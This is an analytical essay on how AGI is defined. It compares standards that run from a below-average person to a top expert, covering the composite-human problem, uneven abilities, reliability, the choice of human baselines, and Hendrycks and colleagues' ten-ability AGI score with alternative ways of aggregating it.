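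In *The number of exceptional people*, Gignac simulated 20 million people with three traits: intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. About 16% were average or better on all three. Only 85 per million were at least two standard deviations above average on all three, and only one person in the whole simulation was at least three above on all three. Two of these are personality traits, and intelligence barely correlates with either, so the figures don't apply to a list of mental abilities. But they show how quickly the number of people who qualify can fall with only three requirements.

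Studies of very gifted people show that one outstanding ability does not guarantee another. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) followed people who, in early adolescence, had ranked in at least the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. These two abilities usually go together, but the researchers could sort participants into three groups: those much stronger in mathematics, those much stronger in verbal reasoning, and those roughly even in both.

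One mind may also be unable to combine all human abilities. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that cognitive abilities can be in tension with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. If she is right, the composite human may be impossible, not just very unlikely, because some of its abilities would interfere with each other. Gopnik thinks similar limits apply to machines.

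Even a composite of *average* abilities would be unusual. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, looked for US Air Force flyers who were close to average on ten body measurements, counting roughly the middle 30% on each as average. Of 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height, 302 of those also had an average chest, and none were average on all ten measurements. The study measured bodies rather than minds, and being near the average is different from being at or above it. But a machine at exactly the median on every mental ability would also have a profile that few people share, and the 1-in-11 figure suggests that most people would fall short of it on at least one ability.

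The composite human also improves over time. Genewein and colleagues point out that education, textbooks and technology make people more capable, which keeps raising any standard based on human performance. In the extreme case, people could match a machine at any task by building a superintelligence and asking it to do the task. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues tie AGI to today's median individual.

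The list of tasks can grow too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to definitions based on beating people at "any" or "most" cognitive tasks because anyone can expand or narrow the set after the fact. A sceptic can add a task whenever a machine masters the existing ones, and among billions of people, somebody will always be able to do it. A company can instead leave out the tasks its system fails.

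### Waiting for the weakest ability

A definition can avoid the composite human and still pick out a machine that is mostly superhuman. Suppose a system has three abilities, scored so that a typical person gets 100 on each. The system starts at 140, 100 and 60, and each score rises by 20 points a year. If the definition requires the level of a typical person in every ability, the system first meets it after two years, when its scores are 180, 140 and 100.

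| | Strongest | Middle | Weakest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 140 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| In one year | 160 | 120 | 80 | 120 |
| In two years | 180 | 140 | 100 | 140 |

The system is at human level now if we average its abilities. If every ability has to reach 100, it won't qualify for two years, and by then its other abilities will be at 180 and 140.

The definition requires only an ordinary human level on each ability, not 180, so a typical person would pass. Uneven progress therefore doesn't raise the threshold as the composite human does. It delays the date on which a machine meets the threshold, and by then the machine has become superhuman at other things. Whether to call it superintelligent depends on what share of its abilities are still weak. If one of three abilities is at 100, the machine clearly does not exceed people in virtually all domains, but it might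 if only one of thirty is.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that all abilities improve equally fast. If engineers focused on the weakest ability and raised it by 40 points a year, the system would qualify after one year, with abilities at 160, 120 and 100. If the weakest ability rose by only 5 points a year while the others kept their pace, the system would take eight years to qualify, and the other abilities would reach 300 and 260. One slowly improving ability could therefore keep a machine from being called AGI even after it had far surpassed people in most respects.

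This argument predates today's language models. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, noted that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first such machine will be much better than a person at many of them and may seem "very super-human". A forum explainer, *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI and…*, likewise predicts that AI will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it reaches human level at all of them.

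AI Impacts considered defining human-level AI as "competitive with a human", with some superhuman talents and some missing skills. It kept the stricter meaning because the looser one is hard to define precisely. If "competitive" means that a company would pay more for the machine than for a person, a microscope could count as superhuman. But AI Impacts warned that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies. This is a considerable drawback because people use the definition to prepare for the predicted events.

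*Relative ability*, a wiki article on the discussion forum LessWrong, recommends against the terms "human-equivalent" and "human-level" because they suggest a humanlike balance of strengths. A machine that roughly matches a person at both conversation and arithmetic is unlikely ever to exist. That seems right, but it is more a reason not to expect such a machine than a reason not to use human ability as a minimum standard.

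A machine with a perfectly even ability profile would still not be equivalent to a person. Genewein and colleagues note that software, unlike a brain, can take in several books within seconds, run faster on faster hardware, and copy itself exactly, memories included. A thousand copies of a system that scores 100 on everything could do things that no typical person can. A definition that counts such effects would classify a human-level machine as superhuman even though its scores had not changed.

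### Fewer mistakes than people make

If a definition doesn't specify how reliable a machine must be, one lucky run could count as success, or the machine could be held to a standard that people don't meet.

If mistakes are independent, a person who makes a mistake in one task out of a hundred has about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000) of completing a thousand tasks without one. A machine that errs once in a thousand tasks is ten times as reliable, but it still has only a 37% chance of a perfect run. Someone who requires a perfect run will fail the machine almost two times out of three and conclude that it is not yet at human level.

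Few people would openly require an AGI to make no mistakes, but they can apply that standard without noticing. A popular AI system talks to millions of people, and its worst blunders circulate widely. Judging the system by those blunders is like judging a person by the worst errors they would make over several lifetimes. It again compares the system with a composite human, who now makes no mistakes in addition to having everyone's talents.

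The demand for very high reliability is often reasonable, since ordinary human mistakes may be unacceptable in a hospital or an airline. But such reliability is a condition for trusting a machine with a particular job, not for general intelligence, just as a surgeon who is not safe enough to operate still has general intelligence.

Error rates also don't show how easy mistakes are to predict or catch. A colleague who doesn't know an answer will often say so, while a language model may invent one. If the model's mistakes are harder to predict or catch, it can be less useful than a person who makes just as many. *AGI considered harmful*, another forum post, suggests a test that handles this fairly well. To pass, a system must be able to fully replace a highly skilled worker, such as a journalist or a paralegal, with only the input and supervision that a person in the role would need. A system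 with strange, hidden errors would fail because it would need more checking than a person, but one that made ordinary errors at an ordinary rate could pass. Choosing a *highly skilled* worker raises the level of comparison, but the test still requires only human reliability.

### Definitions that most people would fail

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a 2025 LessWrong post, is the most direct attack on high thresholds. It opens by objecting that many definitions require AGI to do something only geniuses can do, usually because they require it to do anything that any human can do. That requirement includes much that Einstein could do and almost no one else can, even though it sounds like an ordinary human level.

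The post calls the result an accidental sleight of hand. Writers present AGI as a human-level milestone, then declare it very distant because current models fall far short of a standard that almost no human meets. Some even ask for things no human can do, such as multiplying numbers of any size. Perhaps no person would qualify under such definitions, even though people are the standard examples of general intelligence. The post concludes that any definition should include at least the average person and arguably most people. It proposes separate terms for different levels of ability and reserves "ASI" for the ability to do everything the smartest people can do.

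The practical worry is that if the first milestone with a well-known name is set at genius level, the public may keep hearing "it's not AGI" until AI becomes dangerous.

The argument is a strong objection to strict definitions. A definition of "athlete" that excluded every Olympic medallist would be a bad definition. But the argument doesn't rule out definitions that are too loose. "A system that can hold a conversation" includes most humans but also simple chatbots, so a definition can pass the post's test and still be useless. The post partly deals with this by requiring a general intelligence to be able to approach a wide variety of *novel* problems.

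Some writers accept that people fail the definition and conclude that people are not generally intelligent. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that humans don't satisfy any formal notion of generality, because their competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of natural and cultural tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) agrees that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities. It proposes a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", in which a system quickly adapts to important tasks inside and outside the human domain. Both papers are consistent, and neither presents a superhuman standard as a human one. But if "general" means competent at everything, nothing that exists is general, and the word no longer distinguishes a person from a chess computer.

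*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, makes much the same case as the LessWrong post. It starts from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and objects that "a human" is ambiguous. If it means a top expert at each task, no individual qualifies. Marie Curie won Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry but was not an expert in number theory. If it means someone competent at every task, that is also a high standard, since Einstein did not speak Mandarin.

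Their own account is that general intelligence takes enough breadth and enough depth: ability in many domains, and real competence within them. They list four things that it does not require:

- **Perfection.** A physicist doesn't have to match Einstein's insights to be intelligent.
- **Universality.** Nobody can do every cognitive task.
- **Similarity to humans.** An intelligent alien would not need a human mind or human culture, and neither does a machine.
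- **Superintelligence.** No human meets that standard.

Rejecting universality rules out the composite human as the standard, and rejecting perfection rules out a demand for flawless reliability. The dispute over similarity is about what kind of thing intelligence is, since someone could insist on a humanlike mind without asking for any superhuman ability. Chen and colleagues keep the standard within human reach by using people as the reference cases. The weak point of their account is the word "enough", because two readers could still disagree about whether a given machine has enough breadth. Their claim that current models do has drawn strong criticism, but whether they are right about the standard is a separate question.

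One reply to the LessWrong post argues that people reject earlier definitions more because the machines' abilities are uneven than because the definitions were careless. The commenter says people had assumed that a system able to do everything GPT does would also be able to do everything else people do on a computer. Instead, GPT could analyse differential equations better than most mathematics graduates but could not cite a reference correctly. The post's author answered that the example was already out of date and that models were losing their weak spots. Still, the comment offers a kinder explanation, which is that a short list of tasks used to seem sufficient because everyone expected the remaining abilities to come with it.

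The same commenter suggests a new standard, in which AGI does every computer task as well as a median person with one month of training. The commenter includes the month because most people don't know the rules of chess, yet AGI would be expected to play at a modest level. That is fair, but it brings back a milder composite, because a person would need 83 years to spend a month on each of a thousand tasks. The standard stays human only if the machine, too, may learn each task when it needs to, rather than having to know them all from the start.

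### Is it the word or the milestone that matters?

Some people set a high threshold deliberately, and they defend it with two kinds of argument. The first is that "AGI" really does mean something very demanding. The second is that the demanding milestone is the one that matters. An argument of the second kind can be entirely correct without showing that anyone should call the milestone AGI.

A commenter on the LessWrong post reversed its title, writing "if your AGI definition includes most humans, it sucks". The commenter argued that every interesting thing humanity does is something most humans can't do. On this view, a machine at an average human level would have little to do with the dangers people had discussed for years under the name of AGI, and readers who had learned that AGI might kill everyone would naturally take the term to mean a machine that could do so.

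The claim about interesting achievements is only about importance. A machine that can't do original science may matter less than one that can, but so may a person who can't, and nobody doubts that such a person has general intelligence. The claim about associations does bear on the word's meaning, because readers' learned expectations are part of what a term communicates. But the history behind this claim is doubtful. The post's author replied that Bostrom's book is about superintelligence, and that *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario, attributes human extinction to ASI. The dated definitions don't support a single demanding meaning either, since several require only typical human performance. The commenter may be right about what "AGI" meant to one community of worried readers, and that would be a good reason to be careful when telling them that AGI has arrived.

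The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes treats learning as central to AGI. Another commenter sums up his view as saying that AGI is about being able to figure out something you don't know how to do, as opposed to knowing how to do lots of things. The 2005 book's editors had also required learning. This view explains why people count as generally intelligent despite everything they can't do. It also doesn't require a composite human, since ordinary people work out how to use a new phone or do a new job all the time.

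The post's author agrees with Byrnes about learning but objects that Byrnes requires it at the level of a human genius. In a 2024 FAQ that is also called *Artificial General Intelligence*, Byrnes describes a future AI that someone could give seed capital and ask to found a company. That example is less extreme than the objection suggests, because plenty of people who are not geniuses start companies. Most people never do, though, and many new companies fail. An ordinary person could meet the standard if it only requires a competent attempt, but would fall far short if it requires success nearly every time. The emphasis on learning is sound in both cases, but requiring the higher level needs a separate argument, presumably about what such a machine could do to the world.

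*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of physicist Anthony Aguirre's online essay *Keep the Future Human*, treats "full" AGI as a synonym for superhuman general-purpose AI. Such a system performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can also learn new skills and transfer them. Aguirre acknowledges that no human has this kind of intelligence. He asks readers to imagine the ten most knowledgeable and competent people they know of combined into one tireless individual who speaks 100 languages and works for less than the minimum wage.

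This definition deliberately uses a composite human as its standard. Aguirre rejects "human level" because people differ so much and because AI will be far above them in some abilities and below them in others. He instead sets thresholds by AI's effects on society. This is a good reason to treat the expert threshold as important, since a machine that could replace any expert would change society far more than one that could replace a typical temporary worker. But his only argument for calling that threshold AGI is that recent literature often does. Some of it does, while other recent definitions use the median person. Aguirre also reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform humanity's combined expertise, so he keeps the two terms distinct by setting a higher threshold for each. The qualifier "full" does a lot to prevent confusion, as long as people who quote the definition include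 it.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, combines a modest standard with an extreme one. 程 (2026) reports in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that Hassabis dismisses high scores on fixed benchmarks as optimisation for narrow tasks. In his view, real AGI must have the full range of the human brain's cognition and, above all, be capable of original thought. As a claim about which abilities AGI must cover, this is a fair defence of the word "general". Nearly everyone can remember, plan, learn and imagine, and has an original thought now and then, so a machine that couldn't do one of these things would lack something that ordinary people have.

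But "the human brain" is as ambiguous as "a human". It can refer to what a typical brain does or to the most that any brain has ever done, and Hassabis's proposed test suggests the second meaning. An AI would receive only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and have to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity, without hints. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives a version with a cut-off of 1911 and general relativity as the goal. Passing either version would be very strong evidence of original thought, but failing would prove little, because almost every physicist of the time had the same knowledge as Einstein and failed too.

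Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years. A listener who takes "the full range of human cognition" to describe an ordinary person will picture a capable colleague, but he may mean a machine that could have discovered relativity.

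## Must AGI match the typical person, or an expert?

Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg calls the capable colleague "minimal AGI" and the machine that could have discovered relativity "full AGI". Other writers divide the range differently, and their standards run from below-average human ability to that of the best expert in each field.

### Legg's three tiers

In the Google DeepMind podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". A machine below this level would still fail at things we expect people to manage. If the bar were much higher, many people would fail to meet it, even though we believe people have general intelligence.

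Full AGI covers everything that human cognition can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. Legg separates it from AGI that matches a typical person because engineers might build a machine that can do what most people can without knowing how to make one capable of the most extraordinary human achievements. Superintelligence lies somewhere far beyond full AGI, and Legg admits that every definition of it he has tried had significant problems.

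Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. When he asks people about their very different AGI forecasts, he often finds that they use another definition, and he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen.

Legg proposes a two-stage test for minimal AGI. In the first stage, testers give the system a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which they know how people typically perform. A single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team spends a month or more looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system. If they find nothing, Legg would call it AGI for most practical purposes.

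This test is stricter than Legg's definition, which compares the machine with a typical person. Suppose the first stage has 1,000 tasks and 95% of people can do each one. People would then fail 50 tasks on average, but the machine is not allowed to fail any. Most typical people would therefore fail the test. Allowing the machine to fail as many tasks as a typical person does would fix this.

### The Levels of AGI

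Legg is also one of the authors of the Levels of AGI, the scheme that Morris and colleagues published in 2023. It has six levels, each with a narrow and a general version. The general versions are:

| Level | Performance required | General systems at this level in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
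| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 5: Superhuman, or ASI | Better than all humans | None |

A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI.

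The percentiles for levels 2 to 4 cover only adults who have the skill in question, which matters a lot for rare skills. Suppose a share *s* of all adults have a skill, and everyone without it scores below everyone with it. A system at percentile *p* among skilled adults is then at percentile 100 − *s*(100 − *p*) among all adults. If 90% of adults can read a language, a Competent reader of that language is at the 55th percentile of all adults. If 5% can program, a Competent programmer is at about the 97th.

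"Competent" means roughly ordinary at reading but better than nearly everyone at programming. A Competent AGI has to reach this level on most cognitive tasks, which makes it a mild version of the composite human, since nobody is an average lawyer, accountant, programmer and translator at once. Morris and colleagues match Legg's definition to this level, but it fits only loosely, because people can't typically program and so Legg's minimal AGI wouldn't have to either.

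Morris and colleagues decline to say what proportion of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, because individual people are generally intelligent even though their performance varies across tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scheme treats a system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered. The criticism seems fair, since a system that is expert at a third of all cognitive tasks and hopeless at the rest doesn't fit either category well.

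### Baby, weak and strong

The author of *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* proposes five terms:

- **Baby AGI** solves novel problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average.
- **Weak AGI** has human-level reasoning but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning.
- **Strong AGI** can do everything the average person can do on a computer.
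- **Weak ASI** is on a par with the best humans.
- **Strong ASI** is far above them.

In 2025, the author thought that baby AGI already existed and that weak AGI seemed close. They group the top two together because they suspect that either would be disastrous if it had the wrong goals.

If a machine equalled the best human at every task without surpassing them, Legg would call it full AGI and the LessWrong author would call it weak ASI. Morris and colleagues would call it Exceptional AGI, because they reserve ASI for systems that outperform everyone. Whether the machine counts as superintelligent therefore depends on the definition, even if all three agree on the facts about it.

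### One system, several verdicts

Suppose testers give a system 100 cognitive tasks. It reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 60 of them, falls between the 50th and 90th on another 25, and falls below the 50th on the remaining 15. Those 15 include reading diagrams, remembering last week's work and learning a job over several weeks, all of which typical adults do much better. The system reasons about unfamiliar problems roughly as well as a typical adult.

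The system's place in the Levels of AGI depends on the unstated percentage that "most" stands for. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means 80%, the system is Competent, and if it means 90%, the system is only Emerging. Failing to learn a job could also disqualify the system as general, because Morris and colleagues consider learning new skills a prerequisite.

Legg would not call it minimal AGI, because it fails at things people can typically do. In the LessWrong author's terms, it is a weak AGI but not a strong one. It would also not get the full marks that Hendrycks and colleagues require across ten abilities.

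Other standards fall between these. The commenter proposed a median person with a month of training, but the LessWrong author preferred "appropriate training" and would give the machine the same training if it needed it, because no system could already know an organisation's classified procedures. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* describes a similar "Turing-AGI Test". The computer might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with continuing feedback. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

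Training makes the comparison fairer because it reduces the advantage of a machine that has memorised a great deal, and it avoids penalising a machine or a person for never having seen a particular job. A typical adult could pass this kind of test for many jobs. The hypothetical system would fail for any job that took weeks to learn, because it couldn't retain what it learned.

Burnell and colleagues exclude adults without an upper secondary education from their human sample because many real tasks need knowledge and skills that people usually develop at school. This makes sense if the aim is to predict how useful a system will be. But the restriction leaves out a large share of the world's adults, many of whom never had the chance to finish school, and it probably raises the score a machine has to reach. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that definitions of AGI contain value judgements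 of this kind even when they look purely technical.

| Compared with | Examples | A system it would admit | People it would exclude | The hypothetical system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below-average human | Baby AGI | A weak but real solver of new problems | Very few | Passes |
| Typical adult | Minimal AGI, strong AGI | A capable all-rounder with no specialist skills | About half on any one ability, if "typical" means the median | Fails |
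| Median person after training | The LessWrong commenter's standard | A good learner that starts with little knowledge | About half on any one task | Fails |
| Well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | An all-rounder with school knowledge | Many people with little schooling | Fails |
| Skilled adult | Competent AGI | An average professional in most fields | Everyone, if it covers most fields | Depends on "most" |
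| Top expert | METR's and Aguirre's definitions | A leading specialist in nearly every field | Everyone | Fails |

### People well below the median

About one person in six scores below 85 on an IQ test, where the average is 100. Most of these people have jobs or raise families, find their way around unfamiliar places and work out what to do when something breaks. They suggest an argument against setting the threshold at the median or above:

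1. People well below the median still reason, learn and cope with new situations.
2. Anyone who can do these things across a wide range of situations has general intelligence.
3. A definition that makes median performance necessary for general intelligence says that these people lack it.
4. So the definition is wrong.

The argument is strong, even against the objection to its second step that general intelligence is a matter of degree, as psychologists treat it when they measure *g*. A low score on that scale doesn't make a person a narrow system like a chess computer. Even someone who scores poorly on every subtest can usually move from one kind of problem to a quite different one.

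However, the argument doesn't show that a machine with the same scores would qualify. We count people below the median as generally intelligent because they reason, learn and cope, and their scores are only evidence of this. A machine might get the same scores without these abilities.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a big enough look-up table could in principle handle any typed task, though nobody would call the table intelligent. He compares judging intelligence to judging whether something in a grocery store was grown. A glance is normally enough, but not once you learn that many people have been making things that look like fruit. Similarly, what an answer shows depends partly on whether it came from a human with no phone.

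Maudlin goes further and concludes that output alone could never establish that a machine is intelligent. That conflicts with Morris and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues, who judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. But they can accept the more modest point about evidence and choose tests on which memorised answers don't help. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test questions that the system has never seen, and the LessWrong author requires novel problems.

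Scores can also overstate a machine's abilities. *A bad definition of AGI*, another LessWrong post, describes asking a language model to make a change and then asking whether the change was a good idea. The model's answer amounted to "absolutely not". The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you the haircut you requested and then tells you it looks awful. It argues that such models lack something most humans have, and are in some sense shallow compared with a twelve-year-old, who would do far worse on most exams. This is one anecdote about an older model, and the post concedes that the missing quality is hard to name.

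So average performance isn't necessary for general intelligence, but testers can reasonably ask more of a machine than of a person, because a machine's scores are weaker evidence of general intelligence. Requiring a machine to match a typical adult is a sensible margin of safety. Since the requirement is only for machines, it doesn't imply that people who would fail it lack general intelligence. An expert threshold is harder to defend in this way, because expert scores often depend on specialist knowledge, which is one of the easiest things for a language model to memorise.

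### The calculator argument

Marcus thinks a typical person is the wrong standard for a machine. People are bad at multi-digit arithmetic, but Marcus would never buy a calculator that was only better at it than the average person, or even the best person. We expect a calculator to be right every time and a car to move when we press the accelerator. By the same standard, an AGI should do what people ask, decline what it can't do, and "have the wisdom to know the difference".

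This is a good account of what people want from a tool, but a calculator is reliable partly because it does so little, and its perfect arithmetic doesn't make it general. A person who is bad at arithmetic is no less general for it and can use a calculator, as can an AI system with access to one. If AGI had to be more reliable than the best human at everything, it would be superhuman by definition.

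Marcus's demand that an AGI decline impossible tasks is different, because people can do this fairly well. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities an AGI benchmark should test. A definition can therefore include this part of Marcus's standard and still require only human ability.

Most of Marcus's 2023 examples also fit Legg's standard, because they are things ordinary people do. They included coping with unusual situations while driving, answering questions about a new film, writing a summary without inventing anything, and learning the rules of a game from a short explanation. If the machines of 2023 couldn't do these things, they had failed to match a typical person. That is a reason to think AGI had not arrived, but not a reason to set a higher standard for it.

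Marcus has since used much higher standards. The criteria for his bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, include Pulitzer-calibre writing and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. One reader objected that few people can do such things, and that these criteria were "verging on 'super' intelligence". The reader was right about how high the criteria were, but people can bet on a milestone without defining AGI by it.

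### Finding the humans to compare with

In theory, specifying a population largely answers the objection in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human level" has no fixed reference point. But researchers often fail to find suitable people or test them properly.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, reviewed 101 reports introducing benchmarks made up of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and about 28 more gave a score without saying how many people took the test. Only one mentioned a time limit.

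They then tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing it. Accuracy was 67% when people glimpsed the image and read the question afterwards, and 81% when they read the question first and took their time. On one benchmark the gap was 24 percentage points. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who only glimpsed the image, but only 6 beat those who read the question first and took their time. Depending on which group a company chose for comparison, it could truthfully report that most of these models were above human level or that most were below it.

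The choice of participants also matters. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that researchers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. In data from the ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, they found that a demographic subgroup's success rate on a question differed from the overall rate by about 7 percentage points on average. The gap between two contrasting subgroups could be larger, because the overall rate includes each subgroup's own results.

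Romero and colleagues would like to use the whole world's population as the reference. They rate a task's difficulty by how few people could do it. With a base of 10, one person in ten could do a level 1 task, and one in a hundred could do a level 2 task. Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers asked language models to estimate the world's success rate from the results of known groups, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language.

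To check the method, they had the models predict a full sample's results from one subgroup's results. The predictions were off by only 3 to 4 points on the ICAR, but by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. On TIMSS, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, while the subgroup's unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83. The method therefore ranked questions less accurately than the unadjusted results did on the more culturally varied test, which is a serious problem for a scale meant to cover the whole world.

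The comparison also depends on which tools people can use. A person with a search engine can answer far more history questions than one without, so Burnell and colleagues want human participants to have the same tools as the AI. Morris and colleagues think the right choice may depend on the task. For example, to find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough, it makes sense to compare it with a person driving a car that has modern safety features.

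Better reporting would at least show readers what "human" meant in a particular test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why.

Even with careful recruitment, a typical person's ability is much easier to measure than the best person's. Testing more people gives a more precise estimate of the median, but it tends to raise the top score. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 will be nearly 4 above. Burnell and colleagues mention the option of requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every ability, but note that the uncertainty around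 a maximum is hard to quantify. A machine with the same score could meet that requirement in a study of 100 people and fail it in a study of 10,000.

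## Does a serious gap in one ability disqualify a system?

Even with a well-chosen comparison group, we still have to decide whether a machine that matches people at many things but fails completely at one counts as AGI. In one published assessment of ten abilities, OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for two and zero for another. Depending on how one combines the ten scores, GPT-5 was either a little over halfway to AGI in 2025 or nowhere near it.

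### Ten abilities at 10% each

The assessment comes from the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025. They compare a system with a well-educated adult on ten abilities drawn from CHC theory, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one version of the theory and explains that the AGI score leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

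Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a long list of tasks, with examples and some pass marks. Anyone can try the tasks on a system and work out a score by hand, without relying on an automatic benchmark. The table gives the results Hendrycks and colleagues got, with each ability marked out of ten.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Explain the causes of the Thirty Years' War | 8 | 9 |
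| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Watch a film and answer questions about it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
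| Visual processing | Find the flat pattern that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Neither model earned any points for memory storage. In these tests, the tester gives the system something to remember, such as a 3,000-word story, a phone number or a procedure for cleaning up a dataset. The system then goes through the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, or a week for some tasks. The tester opens a new session so that the system can't reread the conversation, turns off external tools such as internet search, and asks about the material.

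These results are from 2025, and there seem to be no official scores for later models. In August 2026 the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 numbers. The 57% is therefore useful for comparing definitions, but not as a measure of current AI.

The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. For several subjects, the test lists a top grade in an American Advanced Placement exam as the way to earn the marks, which often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better among those who take it. One memory task is to recall a set of 10 to 20 words two days later with at least 90% accuracy, and another is to reproduce a short mathematical proof. I doubt many graduates could do either without rehearsing. Hendrycks and colleagues say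 they are measuring abilities well-educated people frequently have, not a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge. But they also say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list. Far fewer people have all these abilities than have any one of them, so if a single gap disqualifies a machine, most well-educated adults would probably fail too.

### What the average hides

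Adding up the ten scores is the same as taking their average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and sets out a family of alternatives. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the general formula is

M(p) = ((*s*₁^p + … + *s*₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The number *p* controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. As *p* approaches minus infinity, it gives the lowest score.

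GPT-5's scores were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which add up to 57 and average 5.7 out of ten, or 57%. Their product is 0 because the memory score is 0, so the geometric mean is also 0. If the memory score were 1, the product would be 7,257,600, and its tenth root is about 4.9, or 49%. The last column of the table uses a memory score of 3, an improvement that Fourati also simulates.

| Rule | Memory at 0 | Memory at 1 | Memory at 3 |
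| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 57% | 58% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 37% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% | 30% |

With the average, a point gained in mathematics cancels a point lost in memory. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so doubling one score from 1 to 2 raises the result as much as doubling another from 5 to 10. A zero in any ability makes the whole result zero, however high the other scores are. With the lowest-score rule, only the weakest ability counts, so the other nine could improve without changing the result.

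None of these rules works very well for GPT-5. The average barely changes when a system goes from no memory to some memory. The geometric mean changes too much, since a system can earn its first point by recalling the gist of one story after two days. That point would raise GPT-5's score from 0% to 49%, while the next two points of memory together would add less than six percentage points.

Fourati tries to avoid choosing a single rule by averaging the results for every value of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% under the ordinary average (the original figure was 57%) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati supports the lower figures by comparing them with hard benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the two scales differ. A typical person gets about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, while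 the AGI score puts a well-educated adult at 100%.

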